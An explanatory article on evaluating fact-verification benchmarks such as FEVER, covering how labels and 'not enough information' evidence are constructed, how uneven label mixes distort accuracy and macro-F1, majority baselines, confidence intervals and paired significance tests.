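# Evaluating fact-verification systems across languages and domains: uneven labels, two-way scoring and transfer between datasets

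## What a fact-verification benchmark measures

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Researchers in natural language processing build systems that do this automatically and test them on benchmarks, which are collections of claims and evidence that people have already labeled with their answers. A system's score measures how closely its answers match theirs.

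Take the claim "The legal drinking age is 18" and three sentences that a system might receive along with it.

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| In the United Kingdom, shops may sell alcohol to anyone aged 18 or over. | Supported |
| Every state of the USA sets the minimum age for buying alcohol at 21. | Refuted |
| In many countries a shop needs a licence to sell alcohol. | Not enough information |

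Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) make the same point with the drinking-age claim in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, and their data suggest that such cases are common. They turned questions people typed into a search engine into claims and had annotators compare each claim with the sections of a Wikipedia article. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, usually because the claim left out a place or a date.

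Each of the three labels (the last usually shortened to NEI) describes how a claim relates to its evidence, so a claim on its own has no label. A supported claim can be false if the evidence is wrong or out of date, and an NEI claim can be true. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a dataset, VitaminC, around this dependence on evidence. They collected Wikipedia edits that changed a stated fact. One sentence put sales of the Toyota Prius family at 4.7 million, and a later version put them at 5.264 million. The claim that sales exceeded 5 million is refuted by the old sentence and supported by the new one. A model they had trained on older data changed its answer in only 56% of such pairs. With VitaminC examples added to its training, it did so in 86%. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses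 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which the label changes only because a number in the evidence does.

A system can therefore lose points on the benchmark for a factually correct answer. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, gives the example "Statins increase blood cholesterol". Statins lower cholesterol, and GPT-4o answered "refuted". But the dataset supplied no evidence about the claim, so the correct label was "not enough information" (NEI).

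The most common scheme has three labels. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, adds a fourth for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Its example of cherry-picking is the claim that Alice has never lost an election, when the evidence shows she has only ever run unopposed.

### The construction of FEVER

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is the English dataset that most others copy. Annotators built it in two rounds (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). In the claim-writing round, they received a sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, with short definitions of the terms it linked to. They wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. They then altered the claims in six ways. They paraphrased them, negated them, swapped in a similar thing, swapped in a dissimilar thing, made them more general or made them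 more specific. Not all of these changes kept the claim true. The finished claims averaged 9.4 words.

In the labelling round, annotators saw the claim and knew which page it came from, but not the original sentence. They judged whether selected Wikipedia sentences, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it, and recorded those sentences. If nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, they chose NEI. The guidelines were cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. The project avoided calling its labels "true" and "false" because it regarded Wikipedia as only one possible source.

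The labels are fairly reliable. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement on Fleiss's kappa was 0.68, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers checked 227 examples themselves and found four wrong labels. The evidence is less complete, as the ordinary annotators found 72% of the usable sentences that experts identified when searching without a time limit. This matters most for NEI claims, where overlooked evidence means a wrong label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition whose entrants found new evidence. Volunteers re-examined 618 claims and found that 87 labelled NEI were supported or refuted. At least one system had got each of the 618 wrong, so the error rate across the whole dataset is surely lower.

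The original paper splits the claims as follows.

| Split | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved for the competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |
| All | 93,367 | 43,107 | 48,971 | 185,445 |
| Share of all | 50.3% | 23.2% | 26.4% | |

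Other papers usually quote the shares in the bottom row, as *DANFEVER* (Nørregaard and Derczynski) does when it compares FEVER with its own Danish dataset. But no system is scored on that mix. The organisers balanced the development and test sets by discarding claims at random from the larger classes, so systems train on data that are 55% supported and 20% refuted but are scored on equal numbers of claims from each of the three classes.

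The names of the splits can also mislead. For the competition, the organisers used the reserved claims as the test set and listed a development set of 6,666 claims per label, which combines the original development and test sets. "The FEVER development set" can therefore mean 9,999 claims or 19,998. *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) gives FEVER's label mix as 52%, 22% and 26%, which matches the training claims pooled with the larger development set. A reader who took those figures for the test mix would misjudge the scores that follow.

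### Claims and evidence

FEVER's claims are artificial, meaning that annotators wrote them for the dataset, whereas natural claims are ones people made in the world. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) compares a FEVER claim, "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming," with a claim collected from the web. The web claim says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is misleading humanity about climate and sea levels, and that a cooling period driven by the sun is near. It makes at least two assertions and an accusation, and a sentence of evidence may bear on only one of them.

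Natural claims are harder for people as well. Diggelmann and colleagues paired each of 1,535 claims with five Wikipedia sentences, had annotators label each pair, and measured agreement of only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to Fleiss's kappa. The difficulty is partly in deciding how closely the evidence must match the claim. For a claim that seas would rise six metres if the Greenland ice sheet melted, climate scientists accepted evidence with a slightly different figure as support, but a stricter reader might not have.

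The boundary between the two kinds of claim is not always clear. SciFact, for example, contains 1,409 scientific claims that experts wrote for the dataset. Pan and colleagues count them as natural, while Thorne and colleagues, in their paper on search-engine questions, group them with FEVER's. A finding about "natural claims" therefore depends a little on who classified the datasets.

The evidence can also be either gold evidence, which human annotators chose, or retrieved evidence, which a search system found and which may be irrelevant or incomplete. The choice affects measured accuracy. For the baseline experiments in the original FEVER paper, Thorne and colleagues trained a small neural classifier and ran it on the development set. It labelled 80.8% of claims correctly when given gold sentences for the supported and refuted claims, but only 52.1% when given sentences from a search over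 Wikipedia. The second figure fell to 32.6% when a supported or refuted answer also had to come with the right evidence. All three figures are accuracies for the same classifier on the same claims, so any of them could truthfully be reported as "FEVER accuracy".

The official measure in the 2018 FEVER competition was the strictest one, the "FEVER score". It counts a correct "supported" or "refuted" label only if the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence sentences. "Not enough info" (NEI) labels need no evidence. The winning system labeled 68.2% of claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.2%.

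### Two kinds of verifier

Most systems that make the final judgement are either fine-tuned or prompted. A fine-tuned verifier is a general language model trained further on thousands of labelled claim-evidence pairs until it can assign the labels itself. Pan and colleagues, for example, join the claim and the evidence into one string and train RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, to classify it. A prompted verifier is a larger language model that is given instructions instead of this training. As a baseline in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024) give a model the claim and the evidence and ask it to choose among the three labels.

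A verifier may answer from memory instead of using the evidence it is given. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on FEVER claims that the gold evidence supports or refutes. Verifiers cited the sentences behind each verdict, then judged the claim again with those sentences deleted, for four rounds. A verifier that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information" (NEI) once its evidence is gone, so its accuracy against the original labels should fall to almost zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, started at 83.1% accuracy when prompted and kept 56% of that after the first deletion. After ordinary fine-tuning, it started at 96.2% and kept 89% of that.

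Part of this has a harmless explanation, because FEVER's annotators did not record every usable sentence and other evidence may have survived the first deletion. But the fine-tuned model still kept 89% of its score after the fourth. A likelier reason is that its training data held only claims with gold evidence, and therefore no NEI examples, so the model had no chance to learn that answer. When Deng and colleagues added copies of the training examples with the evidence removed and the label set to NEI, the model scored 95.7% and kept less than 1% of that after the first deletion. The two fine-tuned models have similar ordinary accuracy, but only the second depends on the evidence it is given.

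Wrong or ambiguous labels can change which kind of verifier ranks higher. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and judged 117 of them mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, about 16% together. With the original labels, MiniCheck, a small fine-tuned verifier, ranked second, ahead of OpenAI's prompted model o1. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck fifth. However, annotators inspected only examples on which at least one of four prompted models had disagreed with the label. Errors that those models shared with the original annotators would have stayed in, so the cleaned set may slightly favour prompted models.

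### The confusion matrix, precision, recall and F1

Unlike a single accuracy figure, a confusion matrix shows which mistakes a system makes. In the invented example below, a verifier labels 100 pairs, of which 50 are supported, 20 refuted and 30 NEI. The rows give the correct label and the columns the verifier's answer.

| Correct label | Answered supported | Answered refuted | Answered NEI | Total |
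|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Refuted | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| NEI | 4 | 3 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 40 + 10 + 23, so accuracy is 73%. A label's precision is the share of the verifier's answers with that label that are correct. The verifier answered "refuted" 15 times and was right 10 times, so precision is 10/15, or 66.7%. A label's recall is the share of examples with that true label that the verifier finds. It found 10 of the 20 refuted pairs, so recall is 50%.

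F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 57.1% for the refuted label. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of 18%, while their ordinary average is 55%.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
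| Refuted | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| NEI | 65.7% | 76.7% | 70.8% |

The 73% score does not reveal that the verifier misses half of the refuted claims. The matrix also shows that it labelled six of them as supported. For most uses, that is a worse error than labelling them undecided, but neither accuracy nor F1 distinguishes the two errors.

High recall alone can make a system look better than it is. Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on SciFact, and it found 95.5% of the NEI cases, but its F1 for that label was only 69.5%. These scores imply a precision of about 55%, so close to half of its NEI answers were wrong. The model tended to answer NEI, and on another health dataset it recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims.

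Newer benchmarks keep the same setup. *ClaimDB* (2026), which tests claims against large databases, uses the labels entailed, contradicted and not enough information, and defines F1 the same way. Most papers then average the per-label scores into one number, which can be done in more than one way.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call a test "zero-shot" when the system has had no training examples from the dataset used for the test. Strong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of zero-shot test. In zero-shot transfer, researchers train a model on one dataset for the task and test it on another without further training, as when they fine-tune a verifier on FEVER and test it on climate claims. In zero-shot generalization, the model has had no specific training for the task, as when a general language model receives a claim, some evidence and a prompt.

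Other papers use the words differently. Pan and colleagues write "zero-shot generalization" for training on one dataset and testing on another, which Strong and colleagues call transfer. Kumar and Deng and colleagues call that experiment out-of-domain testing and keep "zero-shot" for prompted models. Columns with the same heading in two papers may report different experiments, so it is safest to check what each model was trained on.

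A large language model that was never trained specifically for fact verification may still have seen the answers to a test. Strong and colleagues point out that Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, which may well have included some of the test datasets.

### The choices behind a score

A score on a fact-verification benchmark depends partly on the evaluator's choices. The rule for averaging per-label scores determines how much a rare label counts. Claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI) usually come without gold evidence, so someone has to find or invent some. The evaluator may drop a label that has very few examples, or merge refuted with NEI to leave two labels. A fine-tuned verifier may have been trained on a dataset that doesn't resemble the test set. For a test in Chinese, Arabic, Danish or Russian, the evaluator has to use the datasets that exist,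 which differ from the English ones in their labels, claims and evidence as well as their language. To attribute a gap in scores to language, the evaluator has to hold these other differences constant.

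## Reading a score when labels are uneven

The verifier in the confusion matrix above scored 73% on 50 supported, 20 refuted and 30 NEI pairs. Each label contributes to that figure its share of the test set multiplied by the verifier's recall on it:

accuracy = (share of supported × recall on supported) + (share of refuted × recall on refuted) + (share of NEI × recall on NEI)

For the matrix this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.767 = 0.73. The recalls describe the verifier, but whoever built the test set chose the shares.

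Suppose a verifier has a recall of 0.9 on supported claims, 0.7 on refuted claims and 0.5 on NEI, and we test it on five sets whose label mixes match those of datasets described in a later section.

| Test set | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (FEVER, all claims) | 50.3% | 23.2% | 26.4% | 74.8% |
| Chinese, balanced | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| Danish | 48.8% | 33.7% | 17.6% | 76.2% |
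| Arabic, no NEI | 48.1% | 51.9% | 0% | 79.6% |
| Russian and Ukrainian | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% | 85.2% |

The last row is approximate. In *RU22Fact*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2024) assumed that headlines from reputable news sites were supported, and 4,430 of their 5,829 Russian and Ukrainian claims are such headlines. The table treats the rest as refuted. Each percentage point of NEI claims among them would lower the score by 0.2 points.

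The same verifier scores 15 points higher on the Russian and Ukrainian data than on the Chinese set, and a reader who saw only the last column could easily attribute the gap to language. With any mix of labels, its accuracy would stay between 50% and 90%, its lowest and highest recalls, because accuracy is an average of the recalls weighted by label frequency.

All this assumes that the recalls stay fixed while the label shares change. That is reasonable when the test sets come from one pool of examples. For instance, the random discarding that balanced FEVER's development set left the remaining supported claims no easier or harder than before. The assumption is much weaker across datasets. A system can spot an NEI claim more easily when the text beside it is irrelevant than when the text almost supports or refutes it, so recall on NEI can differ between two datasets with identical label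 shares. A verifier fine-tuned again on data with new label shares will also tend to favour the label that has become common. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, hold per-label behaviour fixed in their worked examples but warn that it rarely stays fixed in real data.

The figures in the table are therefore expected scores. If the verifier's recalls were measured in English and it then scored 75% on the Russian and Ukrainian claims, it would match its English accuracy but still be 10 points below the score expected from the label mix alone.

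### Scores that average over labels

Researchers use several other scores to limit the influence of common labels. These are their values for the same 100-pair confusion matrix.

| Score | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers divided by all answers | 73.0% |
| Weighted F1 | average of the per-label F1 scores, in proportion to each label's frequency | 72.7% |
| Macro-F1, second formula | F1 of the average precision and the average recall | 69.8% |
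| Macro-F1, usual formula | plain average of the per-label F1 scores | 69.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | plain average of the recalls | 68.9% |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | accuracy beyond chance, rescaled | 0.56 |

The spread is modest here because the labels are only mildly uneven. Baygin and colleagues built a confusion matrix with 800, 150 and 50 examples of three labels, on which accuracy is 89.0% and macro-F1 is 70.7%.

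Balanced accuracy depends on how well a system finds the examples of every label, however rare. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls it macro recall and shows that it equals the accuracy the system would have if every label were equally common. It is the only score in the table that stays the same when the mix of labels changes but the recall for each label does not. Like recall, it does not directly account for precision.

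Macro-F1 also weights each label equally, but it depends on precision as well as recall, and precision changes with the proportions of the labels in the test set. Suppose the verifier with recalls of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 labels 4% of supported claims refuted and 6% NEI, 15% of refuted claims supported and 15% NEI, and 30% of NEI claims supported and 20% refuted. On a balanced test set, its accuracy is 70.0% and its macro-F1 is 69.1%. The full RU22Fact test set, which covers four languages, has 2,166 supported, 902 refuted and 148 NEI claims, according to *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). With those proportions, the verifier's accuracy rises to 82.5%, but its macro-F1 falls to 65.9%. It would answer NEI about 340 times and be right 74 times, so its F1 for NEI, which makes up a third of the macro-F1 average, drops from 58% to 30%.

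Macro-F1 has two formulas, and papers do not always specify which they use. The usual one computes F1 for each label and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall across labels, then computes F1 from the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the second is never lower than the first. With three labels it can be up to 44 points higher.

In their extreme two-label example, a classifier labels 100 examples of each class correctly but gives the first label to another 10,000 examples that belong to the second. Its accuracy is about 2%. The first label has about 1% precision and perfect recall, and the second has perfect precision and about 1% recall. Both F1 scores are about 2%, so the usual macro-F1 is also about 2%. But average precision and average recall are both 50.5%, so the second formula gives 50.5%.

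Opitz and Burst recommend the usual formula, which the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, also uses. Opitz read 42 overview papers from recent SemEval competitions in language processing and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. He also quotes a team that developed its system with one macro-F1 formula before learning that the organisers scored it with the other.

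Weighted F1 gives frequent labels more weight and is usually close to accuracy. Opitz could find no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy, which is easier to interpret. Weighted F1 can sometimes rise when a system makes an additional error.

The Matthews correlation, MCC, starts from the accuracy a system would reach by chance if it kept its answer frequencies but ignored the claims. In the matrix, the verifier answers supported, refuted and NEI 50%, 15% and 35% of the time, so chance accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.385. Then:

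MCC = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / √((1 − sum of squared answer shares) × (1 − sum of squared label shares))

This gives 0.345 / √(0.605 × 0.62) = 0.56. MCC's main attraction is that blind guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, whatever the number of labels. MCC still depends on the mix of labels. Baygin and colleagues took a two-label classifier with recalls of 0.8 and 0.9 and reduced the first label's share from half of the examples to one in a thousand. MCC fell from 0.70 to 0.07.

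The choice among these scores can change who wins a competition. Opitz re-scored a 2017 SemEval task on the sentiment of tweets, which the organisers had ranked by balanced accuracy. Two systems tied for first place with 68.1%, but the fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, 66.4%. One of the winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three labels, and the fifth-placed system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. Depending on the label mix, the winner's accuracy could fall as low as 51%, compared with 64% for the fifth-placed system, which is therefore the safer choice when the mix is unknown.

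### What a system scores by always giving the same answer

The majority baseline is the score of a system that always answers with the most frequent label. If a share *p* of the claims is supported, a system that always answers "supported" has recall 1 and precision *p* on that label, so its F1 there is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 on the other labels is zero. With three labels:

| Score | Formula | Balanced | FEVER, all claims | RU22Fact test |
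|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *p* | 33.3% | 50.3% | 67.4% |
| Weighted F1 | 2*p*² / (1 + *p*) | 16.7% | 33.7% | 54.2% |
| Macro-F1 (both formulas) | 2*p* / (3 × (1 + *p*)) | 16.7% | 22.3% | 26.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| MCC | 0/0, set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 70% therefore shows almost no skill on RU22Fact, though it would be a good result on a balanced set. MCC is undefined for a system that gives every claim the same label, but Baygin and colleagues report that scikit-learn returns 0 in that case.

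The majority baseline is too weak a comparison for macro-F1. If a system guesses labels at random, using each as often as it occurs, its precision, recall and F1 for each label all equal that label's share of the data. The shares add up to 1, so with three labels the expected macro-F1 is about 33.3%, however the labels are distributed. Opitz shows that no strategy that ignores the input does better. A verifier with a macro-F1 of 30% on RU22Fact beats the majority baseline but does worse than this random guessing.

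In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested language models on X-Fact, a dataset of claims in 25 languages with seven labels from true to false. Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached 39.5% accuracy after fine-tuning with evidence (reported as micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label). By Kumar and colleagues' label counts, always answering "false" would have scored 38.3%. On claims from new sources, the model scored 47.1%, compared with 46.8% for always answering "false". On languages absent from its training data, it scored 35.8%, compared with 43.5% for always answering "false".

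The model's macro-F1 on the first test set was 15.9%, and guessing by frequency among seven labels gives about 14.3%. So the model had probably learned little more than which labels are common. XLM-R, a far smaller model, reached 57.7% on the same claims, so the task was learnable.

### A label that is missing from the test set

Macro-F1 can be very misleading when a system uses a label that the test set does not contain. The Arabic mix, for example, has 203 supported claims, 219 refuted claims and no NEI. Suppose a verifier labels 183 of the supported claims correctly, 10 as refuted and 10 as NEI. Of the refuted claims, it labels 153 correctly, 26 as supported and 40 as NEI. Its accuracy is 79.6%. Its F1 is 88.8% for supported and 80.1% for refuted, for an average of 84.5%.

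By default, though, scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in either the correct labels or the system's answers. Because the verifier has answered NEI, the average includes an F1 of zero for that label, and macro-F1 is 56.3%. Even a single NEI answer would have lowered the score by a third. A competitor that never answered NEI and had an F1 of 65% on both of the other labels would score 65% and rank higher.

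The fix is to pass the function an explicit list of the labels to average, here supported and refuted. NEI answers still count against the verifier because they lower its recall on those two labels. Setting `zero_division` does not help, because wrong NEI answers make the F1 for NEI zero, not an undefined 0/0.

The opposite mistake is to list all three labels for a test set that lacks one. Baygin and colleagues scored one set of predictions both ways, and macro-F1 fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the list included a label that appeared in neither the test set nor the predictions. In this case the missing label's F1 is 0/0, so setting the option to "not a number" leaves it out of the average.

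Counting absent labels as zero may affect published comparisons. The X-Fact test set of claims from new sources contains no "mostly true" or "mostly false" claims. Kumar and colleagues report that a fine-tuned Llama model, using their method for selecting evidence, has a macro-F1 of 0.67 on claims from familiar sources and 0.41 on claims from new ones. If the second figure averages seven labels, two of their F1 scores must be zero, and the average over the five labels present is 0.57. About 16 points of the 26-point drop would then come from the scoring. If the figure already averages only five labels, the whole drop is real, although it compares an average of seven labels with an average of five.

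Weighted F1 does not have this problem, because it gives an absent label a weight of zero. Balanced accuracy has to leave the label out, because recall is undefined for a label with no examples.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

Evaluators can handle uneven labels by sampling a test set in which every label is equally common, as in FEVER. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, the majority baseline drops to 33.3% for three labels, and the evaluator measures recall on each label from the same number of examples.

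A balanced test set doesn't show how reliable a system's answers will be where the labels are uneven. The verifier with the error pattern above is right in 70% of its NEI answers on a balanced set but in only 22% on the RU22Fact mix. Someone who planned to send every NEI answer to a human researcher would want to know the second figure.

Discarding examples also wastes data. Balancing the RU22Fact test set this way would cut each label to 148 claims, the number labeled NEI, and keep only 444 of 3,216. Copying the rare examples instead adds no information and makes the test set look larger than it is.

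Reweighting gives the same balanced score without discarding any examples. The evaluator computes the recall on each label from all the examples, chooses each label's share in the target mix, and puts both into the accuracy formula. The 100-pair matrix has recalls of 80%, 50% and 76.7%. These give an accuracy of 68.9% for a balanced mix and 71.4% for the RU22Fact mix, compared with the original 73%. The target can be any mix, including the one the evaluator expects in use.

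Recalculating F1 for a different label mix requires the whole confusion matrix, because precision depends on which labels the errors come from. Each row holds the examples with one correct label, and the evaluator multiplies it by that label's target share divided by its original share. To balance the matrix, the factors are 0.667 for supported, 1.667 for refuted and 1.111 for NEI. Correct "refuted" answers rise from 10 to 16.7, and all "refuted" answers from 15 to 21.3. Precision on refuted rises from 66.7% to 78.1%, and F1 from 57.1% to 61.0%. The verifier's behaviour is unchanged, and the scores rise because refuted claims are now more common.

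All of this requires the paper to publish its recalls or its confusion matrix. A reader cannot convert a lone accuracy or macro-F1 to another label mix, because many different sets of recalls produce the same score. Opitz recommends printing per-label recalls whenever there are few labels, since precision depends on the dataset's label mix.

With two labels, recalls and accuracy together also reveal the mix:

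share of the first label = (accuracy − recall on the second) / (recall on the first − recall on the second)

Rounding limits how precisely a reader can work out the share of each label from recall and accuracy. Baygin and colleagues give an example with recalls of 0.95 and 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.83. These figures imply that the first label makes up 20% of the examples, but rounding to two decimals allows anything from 13% to 27%. The same calculation can expose errors. On a single test set, recalls of 0.90 and 0.92 rule out an accuracy of 0.95, because accuracy must lie between the two recalls. Before calling such a result a mistake, a reader should check whether the paper averaged its scores over several test sets, since averaged figures need not fit together exactly.

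### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. For a proportion such as accuracy or recall, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the measured proportion and *n* the number of examples behind it. An accuracy of 57% on the 422 Arabic claims has a margin of 4.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 52% to 62%. For recall, *n* is the number of examples with that label, which can be tiny in a large test set. The RU22Fact development set has 1,600 claims, but only 71 are NEI. A measured recall of 50% on those has a margin of nearly 12 points. To halve a margin, an evaluator needs four times as many examples.

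The formula is unreliable for small samples with proportions near 0% or 100%. For 38 correct answers out of 40, it gives a range from 88% to 102%. Baygin and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval, a version of the calculation that always stays between 0% and 100%, and get 83.5% to 98.6%.

A rare label makes a balanced score less certain. If the verifier with recalls of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 ran on all 3,216 RU22Fact test claims, its plain accuracy would have a margin of 1.3 points and its balanced accuracy a margin of 2.9 points, because 148 NEI claims determine a third of the balanced score. Cutting the set to 148 claims per label would widen the balanced margin to 4.0 points, which is a practical reason to reweight instead.

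F1 and MCC are not simple proportions, so the margin formula does not apply to them. The usual substitute is the bootstrap. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some claims appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Both methods assume that the examples are independent, and in fact-verification data they often are not. CLIMATE-FEVER pairs each claim with five evidence sentences, so a system that misinterprets a claim may get all five pairs wrong. In one of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, 700 measurements come from only 10 people. Treating the measurements as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1% for accuracy, while resampling whole people gives 67.7% to 91.6%. For fact verification, the equivalent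 is to resample whole claims with all their evidence. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) addresses the same problem for macro-F1 and MCC.

### Comparing two systems on one test set

Suppose system A labels 241 of the 422 Arabic claims correctly (57.1%) and system B labels 262 correctly (62.1%). Each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the two ranges overlap, but the test may still be able to separate the systems because both labeled the same claims. A paired test uses only the claims that one system got right and the other got wrong, since the remaining claims give no information about which system is better. Here are two ways the same scores could arise.

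| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 226 | 171 |
| Only A right | 15 | 70 |
| Only B right | 36 | 91 |
| Both wrong | 145 | 90 |

If the systems were equally good, each claim that only one of them gets right would be like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even by dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. In case 1 that is 21 / √51 = 2.9, well past the conventional threshold of 1.96, so B is very probably better. In case 2 it is 21 / √161 = 1.7, so the lead could be luck. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers can't run the test if a paper reports only accuracies. When only a couple of dozen claims separate the systems, computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better.

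Kumar and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their evidence-selection method with several alternatives, and reported the number of claims that only one system in each pair got right. The gains were significant particularly on RU22Fact and on X-Fact claims from familiar sources.

McNemar's test compares accuracy, so it favours whichever system does better on the common labels. The headline results are in macro-F1, and a significant gain in accuracy does not guarantee one in macro-F1. To test the macro-F1 difference, the evaluator can bootstrap it by repeatedly resampling the claims and scoring both systems on each sample. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

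Scores from two different test sets cannot be paired claim by claim, so the margin of error on their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. If a verifier scores about 57% on 422 claims in one language and on 1,000 claims in another, the margins are 4.7 and 3.1 points, and a gap of less than about 5.6 points could be sampling error.

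## How "not enough information" examples are made

FEVER's annotators recorded evidence only for supported and refuted claims, so a "not enough information" (NEI) claim has an empty evidence field. A verifier still needs text as input alongside the claim, both in training and in any test on gold evidence, so the experimenter has to supply it.

Thorne and colleagues tried two fillers for their baseline classifier: a random Wikipedia sentence, and a sentence from the page their search system ranked closest to the claim. The nearest-page version produced the accuracies given earlier, 80.8% on gold evidence and 52.1% on search results. With random sentences, accuracy rose to 88.0% on gold evidence but fell to 50.4% on search results, and the score that also requires the right evidence fell from 32.6% to 23.5%.

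The classifier had learned from random sentences that "not enough information" (NEI) claims come with unrelated text. Search results are usually related to the claim even when they don't settle it, so the classifier labelled many NEI claims supported or refuted.

### Ways of filling the gap

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, call each way of making NEI evidence a construction. Researchers have used at least these:

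| Construction | Text beside the NEI claim | Datasets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty marker | Nothing, or a fixed phrase | FEVER, SciFact, HoVer | The verifier learns to spot missing text |
| Random passage | Text about something else | FEVER, SciFact | The verifier learns to spot a change of topic |
| Search result | Text that resembles the claim | FEVER, SciFact, DanFEVER | The text may settle the claim after all |
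| Cited document | Sentences that experts did not mark as decisive | SciFact | The text may imply an answer |
| Whole abstract | The full summary of a scientific paper | SciFact | The verifier learns that long evidence means NEI |
| Missing fact | Evidence from several articles, less one required fact | HoVer | The remaining facts may be enough |

HoVer is an English dataset whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DanFEVER is the Danish dataset modelled on FEVER.

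Two papers can use the same dataset with different NEI evidence. For FEVER, Pan and colleagues used sentences retrieved by an existing system, so their NEI examples differ from both versions by Thorne and colleagues. For DanFEVER, Strong and colleagues selected the evidence with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) marked the sentences in each SciFact abstract that justify its label. Strong and colleagues paired supported and refuted claims with those sentences, and "not enough information" (NEI) claims with the whole abstract. Pan and colleagues found that SciFact evidence averages 62 tokens at sentence level and 257 for whole abstracts, so length alone is a strong clue to which examples are NEI. A verifier fine-tuned on data prepared this way could score well by relying on length.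 This probably matters little for a prompted model, which has had no chance to learn the pattern.

Search results have the opposite problem, because they can contain an answer the annotators missed. Thorne and colleagues inspected 961 of their system's errors and found that it had retrieved usable new evidence in 210 of them.

Some datasets avoid the gap by having people judge the evidence for undecided claims too. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) required annotators to record the most relevant sentences or table cells for every claim, including those they could not settle. Its NEI examples are realistic but few, at 4,242 of 87,026 claims (about 5%). In CLIMATE-FEVER, annotators labelled sentences found by a search. VitaminC's NEI cases come from Wikipedia edits that add or remove a fact.

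*ClaimDB* creates these examples by giving a language model a question and its answer and having it write claims that the answer neither entails nor contradicts.

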